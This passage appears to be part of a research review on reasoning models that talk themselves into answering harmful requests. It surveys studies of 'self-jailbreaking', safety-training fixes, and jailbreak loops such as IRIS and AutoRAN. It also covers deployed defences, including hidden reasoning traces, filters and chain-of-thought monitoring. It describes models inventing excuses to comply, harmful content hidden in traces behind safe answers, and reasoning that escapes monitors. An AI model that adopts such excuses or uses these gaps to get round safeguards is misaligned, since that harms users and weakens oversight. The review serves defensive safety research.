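| Requests | Plain harmful questions | WildJailbreak requests, probably most of them disguised |
| Judge of the answer | GPT-5, any score above 1 out of 5 | Llama Guard |
| What the trace must contain | A sentence that argues for answering | Recognition of a risk |
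| Share of unsafe answers | 20% to 60% | Nearly 80%; 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1 |

Both shares are fractions of unsafe answers, but the two studies used different requests and different judges. The difference in what a reasoning trace must contain to count as a self-jailbreak probably matters more. Mao and colleagues count cases where the model notes a danger, adds a warning and answers. Yong and Bach's instructions to GPT-5 mention only assumptions about the user or the request, so many of these cases would not count for them.

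Taking only the benign reframings from Mao and colleagues' results brings the figures much closer. For DeepSeek-R1 the share becomes

$$0.937\times0.409\approx 38\%,$$

and for a model at 80% it is about 30%. Both are well inside Yong and Bach's range. The match is rough, since one sentence in Yong and Bach's own worked example, which they labelled as self-jailbreaking, plans an answer that stresses the risks. Still, most of the apparent disagreement goes away once both papers count excuses and not warnings.

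The disguised requests are a separate problem. Mao and colleagues describe WildJailbreak's evaluation set as 2,213 jailbreak prompts. If a prompt falsely claims that a harmful request is for a novel and the trace repeats the claim, the model has accepted a false claim rather than invented an excuse. Yong and Bach's 20% to 60% is the better estimate of spontaneous self-jailbreaking, although it comes mostly from small models with little safety training.

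### Does the excuse cause the answer?

Mao and colleagues also switched reasoning off, and the result casts doubt on reading their 80% as the share of harmful answers caused by reasoning. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of the WildJailbreak requests with reasoning and 30.9% without it. If 80% of the harmful answers had depended on reasoning, switching it off should have left harmful answers to about 8% of requests. The net increase from reasoning was 10.6 points, or about a quarter of the harmful answers. Reasoning may also have prevented some harmful answers, in which case it caused more than the net figure, but a model clearly doesn't need to write out a justification before complying. The increase was smaller for the other two Qwen3 models, at 6.0 and 3.3 points.

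Yong and Bach's own measurements also indicate that training on 1,000 worked problems made s1.1-7B inclined to comply before it wrote any justification. They compared compliance scores for s1.1-7B and the Qwen chat model at the last token of the request, before either model had written anything. The score was strongly negative for Qwen and strongly positive for s1.1-7B.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, using Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They trained a linear probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probes had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance, so the information was in the model's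 internal state.

The reasoning trace can still matter when the model's compliance is predictable from the start. A model might start out inclined to comply, write an excuse for that reason, and comply only because the excuse overcomes its training to refuse.

Ri and colleagues' second experiment looked at those steps in between. Three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Wherever a trace swung from one side to the other, the team cut it just before and just after the swing and had the model write 100 answers from each point. Between 71% and 92% of the swings, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to how often it refused:

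| Model | Swings per trace | Swings with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 |

About three-quarters of the swings in the text came when at least 95% of the answers were already on one side, and these didn't change the model's behaviour. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so models do sometimes argue themselves into a different decision.

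This is the best evidence yet that most visible deliberation about safety doesn't affect the model's decision, though it may overstate the case. With 100 answers on each side, a refusal rate of 50% would have to change by about 14 points to count as significant, so the test would miss many smaller effects. The test also pooled harmful requests with harmless ones, and shifts towards refusal with shifts towards compliance. Yong and Bach's cases are all shifts towards compliance on harmful requests, in models that Ri and colleagues didn't test.

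In Yang and colleagues' experiment from the previous section, swapping in a trace from a steered run reversed almost half of the refusals, so a whole trace can matter even if single sentences seldom do. But an excuse in the trace was not enough to make one retrained model comply. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with some safety examples, it still wrote self-jailbreaking sentences in about 37% of the cases where it answered safely.

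The account that fits most of this evidence has two parts. Reasoning training makes a model more inclined to comply from the start, and in most cases the excuse follows from that inclination. When the model is close to undecided, the excuse can tip it towards an answer. Kini and colleagues provide a formula that separates the two effects. For a request $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $y$, the total change from the chat model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reasoning model $\pi$ is

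$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y,z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y,z\mid x)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the change in what the model writes in its trace, and the second is the change in how it answers given a trace. If the second term were close to zero on harmful requests, the original chat model would give much the same answers as the reasoning model after reading the reasoning model's traces, and the loss of refusals would have to come from the content of those traces. A large second term would mean training had also changed how the model answers after the same reasoning. Kini and colleagues published only totals, not the two terms separately.

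### What a 500-token limit might change

Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, at most a page of text. Reasoning models often write far more, so many traces probably stopped before the model had finished. If a model was cut off while considering an excuse it would have rejected, the limit may have raised the rate of harmful answers. But a longer trace also gives a model more chances to produce an excuse. The traces that Yong and Bach labelled by hand averaged about 33 sentences, and a single self-jailbreaking sentence was enough for a trace to count as self-jailbreaking. With no limit, the share of harmful answers that follow an excuse could well be higher than 20% to 60%.

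Other experiments suggest that the limit had only a modest effect on the answers. Wu and colleagues found that the length of the trace made almost no difference to refusals of plainly harmful requests. Ri and colleagues cut traces at several points and had their models answer eight times from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals from one cut, their measure of disagreement is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about the value when 19 of 20 answers are refusals. However, this only measures agreement among answers from the same cut, and a model's answers could agree at one cut and then agree on the opposite conclusion at a later one.

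Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models were safer with a very brief reasoning trace than with a normal one, so the limit may have hidden some harmful answers from those two of the nine models. Running all nine with no limit would be an easy way to settle this, since the models are public.

### Larger and commercial models

Yong and Bach presented their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and Mao and colleagues published theirs in the Findings of ACL 2026. The other 2026 studies described here support parts of both papers, but none repeats either experiment in full. Kini and colleagues confirm that reasoning training can damage refusal, but only for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues find that three of their four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was switched on. None of these studies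 measured spontaneous self-jailbreaking in the leading commercial models. The largest model with a published self-jailbreaking rate is still DeepSeek-R1, which Mao and colleagues tested mostly on disguised requests.

Of the four models, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave explicit safety training, comes closest to testing a commercial developer's methods. It complied with 26.5% of Ri and colleagues' difficult harmful requests, compared with 47% to 87% for the other three. Its traces switched between refusal and compliance least often, and turning reasoning on made it refuse more. However, it also refused 45% of the harmless requests. One small model can't represent the much larger ones that companies sell, but the result suggests that reasoning need not make a model more compliant if its developer has also trained it on safety.

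Outsiders could repeat part of Yong and Bach's experiment on a commercial model by sending it plain harmful requests and counting how many it answers. The rest requires reading the model's full reasoning trace, which outsiders can't do if the company hides or summarises it.

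## Training models to keep a refusal through their reasoning

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked problems made s1.1-7B answer most requests that were plainly harmful. Yong and Bach found that mixing 50 examples of safety reasoning into the same training removed nearly all of that effect. Other teams have tried larger sets, reasoning traces that the model itself corrects, and deliberate training on bad reasoning. These methods work well on requests that resemble the training data but much less well against attackers who change their approach.

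### What a safety reasoning example contains

A safety reasoning example adds a reasoning trace between the harmful request and the refusal. In the trace, the bookshop assistant might note that the customer wants the ending, recall the rule against revealing endings, check for an exception, and decide to decline and offer a spoiler-free review. The model learns to write both the trace and the refusal. Deliberative alignment works this way, but OpenAI kept the training data private.

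Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a public set of 1,000 training examples, each containing a harmful request, a reasoning trace and an answer. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a trace and an answer for each request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics and sources.

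Training on STAR-1 raised the average safety rate of five DeepSeek distilled models by 40 points and lowered their average reasoning score by 1.1 points. To find out what the traces contributed, Wang and colleagues deleted them and trained on the requests and refusals alone. The table gives the share of safe answers:

| Model | Before training | Full examples | Traces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
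| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B chat model | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B chat model | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning models needed the traces, while the chat models did slightly better without them. Reasoning models probably need them because refusals alone teach a model how to end its response but not how to reason first, so it keeps writing the same kind of trace as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on the traces, but this is hard to tell from three reasoning models, since the one that depended on them least is also the only Llama model.

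### Fifty examples and the excuses that remained

Wang and colleagues added safety training to models that could already reason. Yong and Bach instead started from the Qwen chat model and retrained it on the s1.1 problems combined with a random 5% of STAR-1. The result, SAFE-S1.1-7B, gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the StrongREJECT questions, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. Its scores on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics did not fall.

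Three known attacks raised the attack success rate for SAFE-S1.1-7B to between 14% and 17%, and on WildJailbreak it reached 19.7%. The original model's rates on these tests were between 85% and 92%. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much. In a comparison of 8B Llama models, the success rate on WildJailbreak was 24.6% after training on 50 examples and 21.4% after training on the full STAR-1 set. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data should include both disguised and plain requests.

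About 37% of SAFE-S1.1-7B's safe outputs still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. The safety examples had lowered the model's compliance score, which reasoning training had raised. So the safety training seems to have made the model less likely to comply while leaving much of its self-jailbreaking reasoning in place. This fits the account in which such reasoning matters mainly when a model is almost equally likely to comply or refuse. It also suggests that the safety training could fail if something else made the model more compliant again, although Yong and Bach did not test this.

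Some of the 37% may not be a fault. In the paper's example, the model considers whether it could discuss the history of a type of malware, supposes that the user might be curious or studying, and decides to refuse anyway. A careful person might think the same way. Yong and Bach's rates for the original model cover only harmful answers, so we can't tell whether the excuses became rarer.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats unsafe reasoning as a problem even when the answer that follows is safe. Its method, SARA, uses reinforcement learning to reward both safe reasoning and safe answers, on the grounds that rewarding only the answer can leave the reasoning unsafe. Rewarding only the answer can't fully explain the excuses, because SAFE-S1.1-7B learned from complete traces and still wrote them.

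### Repairing the step that failed

Mao and colleagues designed Chain-of-Guardrail to correct only the part of a trace where the reasoning goes wrong. It uses their three stages of risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy:

1. The model responds to harmful requests from a collection of 15,000.
2. The researchers divide each trace into the three stages, and a classifier identifies the type of self-jailbreak, such as giving a warning and then answering.
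3. The model repairs its own trace, with instructions that depend on the type.
4. It writes a new answer that follows from the repaired trace.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on about 14,000 of the results.

The third step has two versions, Safety Recomposition and Safety Backtrack. Suppose the bookshop assistant notes that endings are off limits, guesses that the customer has read the book, and plans to answer. Safety Recomposition keeps the first thought and rewrites the other two. Safety Backtrack keeps all three and adds a self-check, which might point out that the customer never mentioned having read the book.

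Safety Backtrack has an obvious danger, which is that the model could learn the excuse along with the correction. Mao and colleagues prevent this by masking the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains only the tokens of the self-check and the final answer. The flawed reasoning is still part of $y_{<t}$, the text that the model reads before each token, but training does not make the model more likely to write it. Safety Recomposition needs no mask because its training text no longer contains the flawed stages.

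Without the mask, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.8% to 59.8% on a set of PAIR prompts.

### The cost in reasoning ability

Mao and colleagues compared their method with STAR-1 and with SafeKey, which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built around a single sentence in the trace. Reasoning models usually start by restating the request, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that the next sentence tends to show whether the answer will be safe. This agrees with what Yamaguchi and colleagues found about opening sentences.

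SafeKey adds two tasks to training on STAR-1. In the first, a small classifier predicts from the model's activations whether the request is harmful, and training adjusts the model to make that prediction easier. In the second, the model writes the key sentence with the original request hidden, so it must rely on its own restatement of the request. On a 7B model, the first task cut the average rate of harmful responses from 25.6% to 18.5%, while the second task alone cut it only to 24.8%.

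Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with each method, then averaged its results over five safety tests and four tests of science, mathematics and programming:

| Training | Attack success | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0 |

Safety Recomposition's safety lead over SafeKey comes mostly from one test, Sorry-Bench, where plain harmful requests succeeded 7.3% of the time with Safety Recomposition and 20.0% with SafeKey. SafeKey did better on StrongREJECT and the PAIR prompts. The larger difference is in reasoning, where SafeKey lowered the model's score by about 11 points and STAR-1 by about 9.

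Those losses are surprising, because both methods had caused almost no loss in their own papers. SafeKey's models had even scored 0.8% higher on general ability than the models they started from. The choice of model may explain much of the difference. Both papers used models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the STAR-1 traces, so the safety data resembled what the models already wrote. Qwen3 writes in a different style. After training on STAR-1, Qwen3-32B's average response to a hard science question shrank from about 5,150 tokens to 3,560. With Safety Recomposition, in which the model rewrites its own traces, the average was about 4,830.

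Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the results depend on which model generates the traces. Some reasoning models with strong safety were poor teachers for certain students, and traces from weaker teachers reduced students' general ability more, even when they improved safety.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repairing individual steps. Mao and colleagues trained with one fifth of the learning rate they used for STAR-1, so each update changed the model less, and with about 14 times as many examples. SafeKey's scores on two of the four reasoning tests are also identical to those of SafeChain, a training set from Jiang and colleagues, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. A fairer test would have Qwen3 write its own traces for the STAR-1 requests and train on them with the same settings.

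### Practice at recovering

A model trained only on good reasoning gets no practice at abandoning a bad line of thought. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made larger models continue from the first 200 words of reasoning traces by the least safe of DeepSeek's distilled models. The 32B model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72% to 35%.

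During reinforcement learning, the RECAP method pairs some harmful requests with the start of an unsafe reasoning trace, and some harmless ones with the start of an overcautious trace. The model writes the rest and gets a high reward only if it recovers and answers appropriately. As in Safety Backtrack, training does not reinforce the flawed text. Compared with the same kind of reinforcement learning without these flawed openings, RECAP improved safety by 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, averaged over two models. It also made the models more helpful on harmless requests and maintained their mathematics scores.

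*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used supervised examples for the same purpose. A teacher model inserted a lapse and a correction into otherwise sound reasoning traces. In 800 examples the lapse was a temptation to help with a harmful request, and in 200 it was needless hesitation over a harmless one.

Zhu and colleagues trained on the whole trace, including the lapse. This seems to conflict with Mao and colleagues' finding that a model becomes much less safe if it learns the flawed reasoning. The amount of flawed text may explain the difference. In AdvChain, each lapse comes between passages of sound reasoning and is corrected immediately. In Safety Backtrack, the model's entire original argument for answering comes before the self-check.

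Zhu and colleagues argue that small errors in a trace grow into large ones. They selected traces that started safely and led to harmful answers, then rated each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The average rose from below 1.5 to above 4, but selecting traces this way made a rise almost certain. The ratings can be used to describe how such failures unfold, but not to estimate how often small errors lead to them.

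### Training on the attacks themselves

Liang and colleagues used AutoRAN, their automated attack on reasoning models, to make training data for Qwen3-8B. They collected 500 successful attacks, set some aside for testing, and added an equal amount of data on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They trained a reward model on this data and used it for reinforcement learning. AutoRAN's success rate fell from 100% to 8%. Training on the original harmful requests, without AutoRAN's disguises, reduced it only to 76%.

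The test attacks used the same narrative template as the training attacks. In a harder test, Liang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 attacks from four templates, then tested it on attacks from those four and from four new ones. The attacks succeeded 6% to 10% of the time with the familiar templates and 86% to 92% of the time with the new ones. The model had mostly learned to recognise particular stories, so the training does little to stop an attacker who can invent another.

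SAFE-S1.1-7B seems to contradict this, since it resisted most WildJailbreak prompts after training only on plain requests. Peng and colleagues also report that RECAP's gains extend to kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. But WildJailbreak is a fixed list of prompts, while AutoRAN revises the ones that fail, so a model that resists 80% of fixed prompts may still comply with most attackers who keep trying.

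### Refusing too much

XSTest checks whether a model refuses too much, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a 7B model answered 94.4% of these questions before further training, 77.2% after training on STAR-1, and 70.4% after training with SafeKey. The drop with SafeKey was smaller for the 14B model, from 97.4% to 83.2%. Zhou and colleagues argue that such borderline questions are rare in real use.

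The STAR-1 team tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests by also training on 915 harmless requests that resembled its harmful ones. Across two models, the share of XSTest questions answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The SafeKey figures come from training that already included these harmless requests. Liang and colleagues' training caused a smaller increase in XSTest refusals, from 9.2% to 10.8%.

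The biggest gap in the case for Chain-of-Guardrail is that Mao and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and all their training requests were harmful. A model that refused every question containing a dangerous word could score close to zero on tests of plain harmful requests and still do well in mathematics. Yong and Bach report no over-refusal test for SAFE-S1.1-7B either.

### Judges, small models and the work of 2026

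Unsafe rates after similar training can differ widely depending on the judge. Using Llama Guard, Wang and colleagues found that a 7B distilled model gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of 250 WildJailbreak requests after training on STAR-1. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on STAR-1 and the harmless look-alikes, and got 42.0%. They counted only responses that GPT-4o gave the highest harm score, but GPT-4o read the trace as well as the answer. The added harmless examples probably account for a few points of the gap, and harmful material in the traces may account for most of the rest.

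GPT-4o, which judged SafeKey's models, had also selected the STAR-1 examples used to train them. Mao and colleagues did more to check their judge, whose safety labels correlated at 0.87 and 0.89 with those of two human experts. This agreement makes a large error in their safety results less likely, but they did not test for over-refusal.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. Zhu and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues used two models of 8 and 14 billion, and STAR-1 and Chain-of-Guardrail used none larger than 32 billion. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reports safety training on a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which an automatic check can assign. The trained model's reasoning was significantly safer than that of the comparison models, and the training preserved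 its mathematics, coding and knowledge scores. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to prevent this kind of training from working.

Other methods from 2026 differ mainly in what they try to change:

- *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) locates the problem in the structure of the reasoning and alters that structure with 1,000 supervised examples.
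- *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) teaches models to understand safety through verification.
- *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds a penalty to counter the loss of safety that reasoning training causes, and mainly tests it on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The last of these could suit developers best if it works on larger models, because the model would keep its refusal and they would not have to repair it.

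### Untested against IRIS

None of these results comes from a loop like IRIS. Mao and colleagues used stored PAIR prompts that Vicuna had written, so the prompts were not adapted to the newly trained model. Peng and colleagues attacked RECAP repeatedly, but by overriding its reasoning, which requires access to the trace.

Liang and colleagues' test comes closest. The target was Qwen3-8B and AutoRAN's attacker was a modified version of the same model, so the two were about equally capable, as the attacker and target are in IRIS. But because the modified version wrote the prompts, the attack never had to persuade the target to help write them.

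In Zhou and colleagues' tests on conversations with several turns, training on STAR-1 with the look-alikes left the rate of harmful responses unchanged on the 14B model and raised it from 42.7% to 48.3% on the 8B model. SafeKey lowered the 8B model's rate only to 39.9%. These tests also used stored attacks, but IRIS takes several turns too. A model that has learned to check each request against a rule might explain its refusal and then decline to write the new prompt, or it might help with both.

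Running IRIS on s1.1-7B and SAFE-S1.1-7B would take no more than 12 queries per request. Recording the step at which each model stopped cooperating would show whether the 50 examples protect the model beyond its first refusal.

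## Hiding reasoning, filtering outputs and other protections in deployed systems

Safety training changes the model itself, but a company that sells access to a model can also control what users see, what text reaches the model, what text leaves it and how often they can retry.

In the bookshop example, the customer asks for the ending, gets a refusal, finds out the reason, sends a reworded question and reads the reply. If the reply is another refusal, the customer goes round again. Each protection breaks this loop at a different point, and each has a cost:

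| Protection | Step it interrupts | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief refusals | Learning why the model refused | Honest users whom the model has misunderstood |
| Hidden or summarised traces | Reading the model's reasons and copying its style | Users and outside researchers |
| Input filters | Getting the reworded request to the model | People whose harmless requests look dangerous |
| Separate handling of reasoning-like text | Getting the model to accept forged reasoning as its own | People who quote a trace for good reasons |
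| Output filters | Receiving the harmful answer | Everyone, through delays and false alarms |
| Detection across attempts | Starting the next round | People who reword an innocent question |

### Brief refusals and explained ones

Refusing without giving reasons would not be enough to stop IRIS, because GPT-4 often refused briefly and explained itself only when asked. To stop the attack, a model would also have to decline to explain itself, or explain itself and then decline to reword the request.

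Declining to reword is probably the better choice, because it removes the step that produces the new prompt and still lets an honest user find out what went wrong. But it would not protect a model against the final step of IRIS, which often worked on the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo without any explanation or rewriting.

Honest users need explanations because models still refuse harmless questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. Every model fully answered at least 92.8% of them, but each wholly or partly refused between 16% and 36% of the questions in its worst category. When they asked a distilled DeepSeek model about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information. That reason makes no sense, but it lets the user see that the model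 misunderstood the question, which a bare refusal would not.

Training models to give bare refusals may also produce more false ones, as Kim and Kim's experiments suggest.

### What four companies show in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of the models they host. OpenAI sets out its policy in its developer guide to reasoning models, Anthropic in Anthropic's *Thinking*, and Google in Google's *Gemini thinking*. DeepSeek returns the reasoning next to the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains. These policies apply to developers who use the companies' programming interfaces:

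| Company | Raw reasoning | Summary | Reasons in its documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2) | Withheld | On request | Protection against distillation |
| Anthropic (Claude 5 and later) | Withheld | On request | Preventing misuse, mainly distillation; privacy |
| Google (Gemini 3.5, June 2026) | Withheld | On request | No reason for withholding; summaries give insight into the reasoning |
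| DeepSeek (V4, August 2026) | Returned | None | Better answers from reasoning first; no reason for displaying it |

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and reasoning traces are especially useful for it. DeepSeek has treated this as a benefit, telling users in the documentation for an earlier reasoning model that they could "view, display, and distill" the model's reasoning.

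The three companies that withhold reasoning still need the model to have access to it later in a conversation, so they send it to the developer encrypted and the developer sends it back. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that users could still sometimes get Claude to reveal the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's interface now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. The check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2 that discards the reasoning if a developer has edited the part of the conversation that precedes it.

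On several recent models, Anthropic may also refuse requests to write out internal reasoning in the answer. The explanation step in IRIS is similar but isn't clearly covered, since a model can give a reason for refusing without repeating its reasoning trace.

Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their full reasoning trace. OpenAI notes in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

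### How much hiding helps

Hiding the reasoning trace removes the most informative account of why a model refused, but AutoRAN was almost as effective without it. H-CoT also worked on o3-mini using material based on another model's reasoning. Attackers can also study the reasoning style of open models, and DeepSeek still displays the reasoning of its newest models.

Hiding a model's reasoning is a weak defence against jailbreaks, which may need only one passable imitation of a reasoning trace. It makes more sense against distillation, which takes large numbers of genuine traces. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because a model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

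Another reason OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024 was to keep it useful for safety monitoring. If the public could read raw traces, the company would have an incentive to train the model to make them look acceptable, and the model might learn to leave out the thoughts a monitor needs.

Such monitors are the main reason to keep reasoning readable to somebody. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. OpenAI uses this as one layer of protection, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review, according to its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

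A company can hide a model's reasoning trace from its customers and still monitor it. But outside researchers can't repeat work like Yong and Bach's on a model whose trace is hidden. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An outside investigator who has only a summary of the trace can't check what the summary omits.

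The companies themselves may also see less readable reasoning. In September 2026, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could itself start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki was among about forty researchers who had asked developers in July 2025 to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results.

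### Harm behind a harmless answer

A stronger safety argument for hiding traces is that they can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Zhou and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller distilled model, using GPT-4o to judge the trace and the answer separately by the same criteria. The four test sets covered breaches of law and company policy (AIR-Bench), help with cyberattacks (MITRE), malicious use of a code-running tool, and jailbreak prompts (WildGuard). Both models' traces were less safe than their answers on all four.

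The published figures also put a lower limit on how often a safe answer followed an unsafe trace. If $P(A)$ is the share of safe answers and $P(T)$ the share of safe traces, then even if every safe trace led to a safe answer, the share of safe answers with an unsafe trace behind them would be

$$\frac{P(A)-P(T)}{P(A)}.$$

For DeepSeek-R1 this gives:

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces | Safe answers with an unsafe trace, at least |
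|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 6% |
| MITRE | 7.4% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Code-running tool | 49.6% | 38.9% | 22% |
| WildGuard | 33.2% | 18.9% | 43% |

On the jailbreak prompts, checking only the final answer would therefore have passed many responses that showed the user unsafe text just above the refusal. The exact figure is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues report a 73.9% attack success rate for R1 on WildGuard, which would make 26.1% of answers safe instead of 33.2%.

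The unsafe traces also varied in severity. In the worse cases, the model worked through harmful methods before deciding to refuse. In others, it noticed the risk early and mentioned some general information while looking for a safer way to help. Zhou and colleagues consider the latter traces less severe because the information doesn't directly serve the harmful request, but they don't report how many there were of each kind.

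In those experiments, the harmful trace was a by-product of a harmful request. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, instead tried to produce harmful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the reasoning contained harmful content and the answer kept its original meaning. Across five sets of questions, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time on average against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and o4-mini. A filter that reads only the answer would miss the attack, because the answer's meaning doesn't change. Wang and Wang are most concerned about medicine, law and teaching, where people rely on the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

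OpenAI doesn't return o4-mini's raw reasoning, so for that model the harmful steps were presumably in a summary or in the reply itself. Hiding the raw reasoning isn't enough if a product displays another version of it. Anthropic, for example, has a separate model summarize the reasoning and says the summaries preserve its key ideas, which could include harmful ones. A company that displays any reasoning needs to check that text as carefully as it checks the answer.

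An agent is a system that plans and acts through tools, so its intermediate steps can do harm even if nobody reads them. A filter on the final message can't undo an action the agent has already taken. Mia and colleagues ran nine attacks against two small open models with various defences. They found that a defence could remove the unsafe final response while the planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe.

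### What filters add, and what they cost

The timing of a filter matters as much as its accuracy. In early 2025, Kuo and colleagues saw DeepSeek's chat service display harmful answers before its moderation system covered them with a refusal, which gave users a chance to read them. A filter protects people only if it checks the text before the service displays it, which makes every user wait a little longer.

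Filters also get credit for refusals that the model would have made without them. Mia and colleagues argue that a filter should be measured by how much it improves on the model's own refusals. If attacks succeed 6% of the time without a filter and 5% with one, the filter has lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. Mia and colleagues found that the improvement varied with the model, the attack and the part of the system under attack, and could come with more false refusals, worse answers and longer delays. Many defences run the model again or call a second one, and an agent may have to repeat this extra computation at every step.

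A filter doesn't have to read text. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of a jailbreak in a model's activations. They recorded the activations for jailbreak prompts and harmless ones and stacked them into a three-dimensional table $\mathcal{X}$, indexed by prompt, position in the text and activation. They then approximated the table as a sum of simple patterns:

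$$\mathcal{X}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\circ b_r\circ c_r.$$

The values in $a_r$ measure how strongly each prompt shows pattern $r$, $b_r$ and $c_r$ describe the pattern across positions and activations, respectively, and $\circ$ is the outer product. At each layer, a small classifier learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart using the $a_r$ values. For each new prompt, the system skipped the layers that showed the strongest signs of a jailbreak.

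The method blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, so that the model's own refusals would not obscure the effect. The results therefore don't show how much the method would add to a model that already refuses harmful requests. In a public service where 100 of every 100,000 requests were jailbreaks, the system would, at these rates, stop 78 of them and disrupt about 6,000 harmless requests. A company could use such a detector to decide which conversations need a closer look, but hardly to block them outright.

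### Imitated reasoning and repeated attempts

Companies can control the part of a conversation reserved for the model's reasoning. When Anthropic returns an empty reasoning block, it ignores any text the developer adds to that block. DeepSeek ignores earlier reasoning that a developer sends back, unless the model used tools in that turn. These rules keep outside text from being labeled as reasoning, but the forgeries that Ye and colleagues studied were in the user's own message and worked by imitating the style of reasoning.

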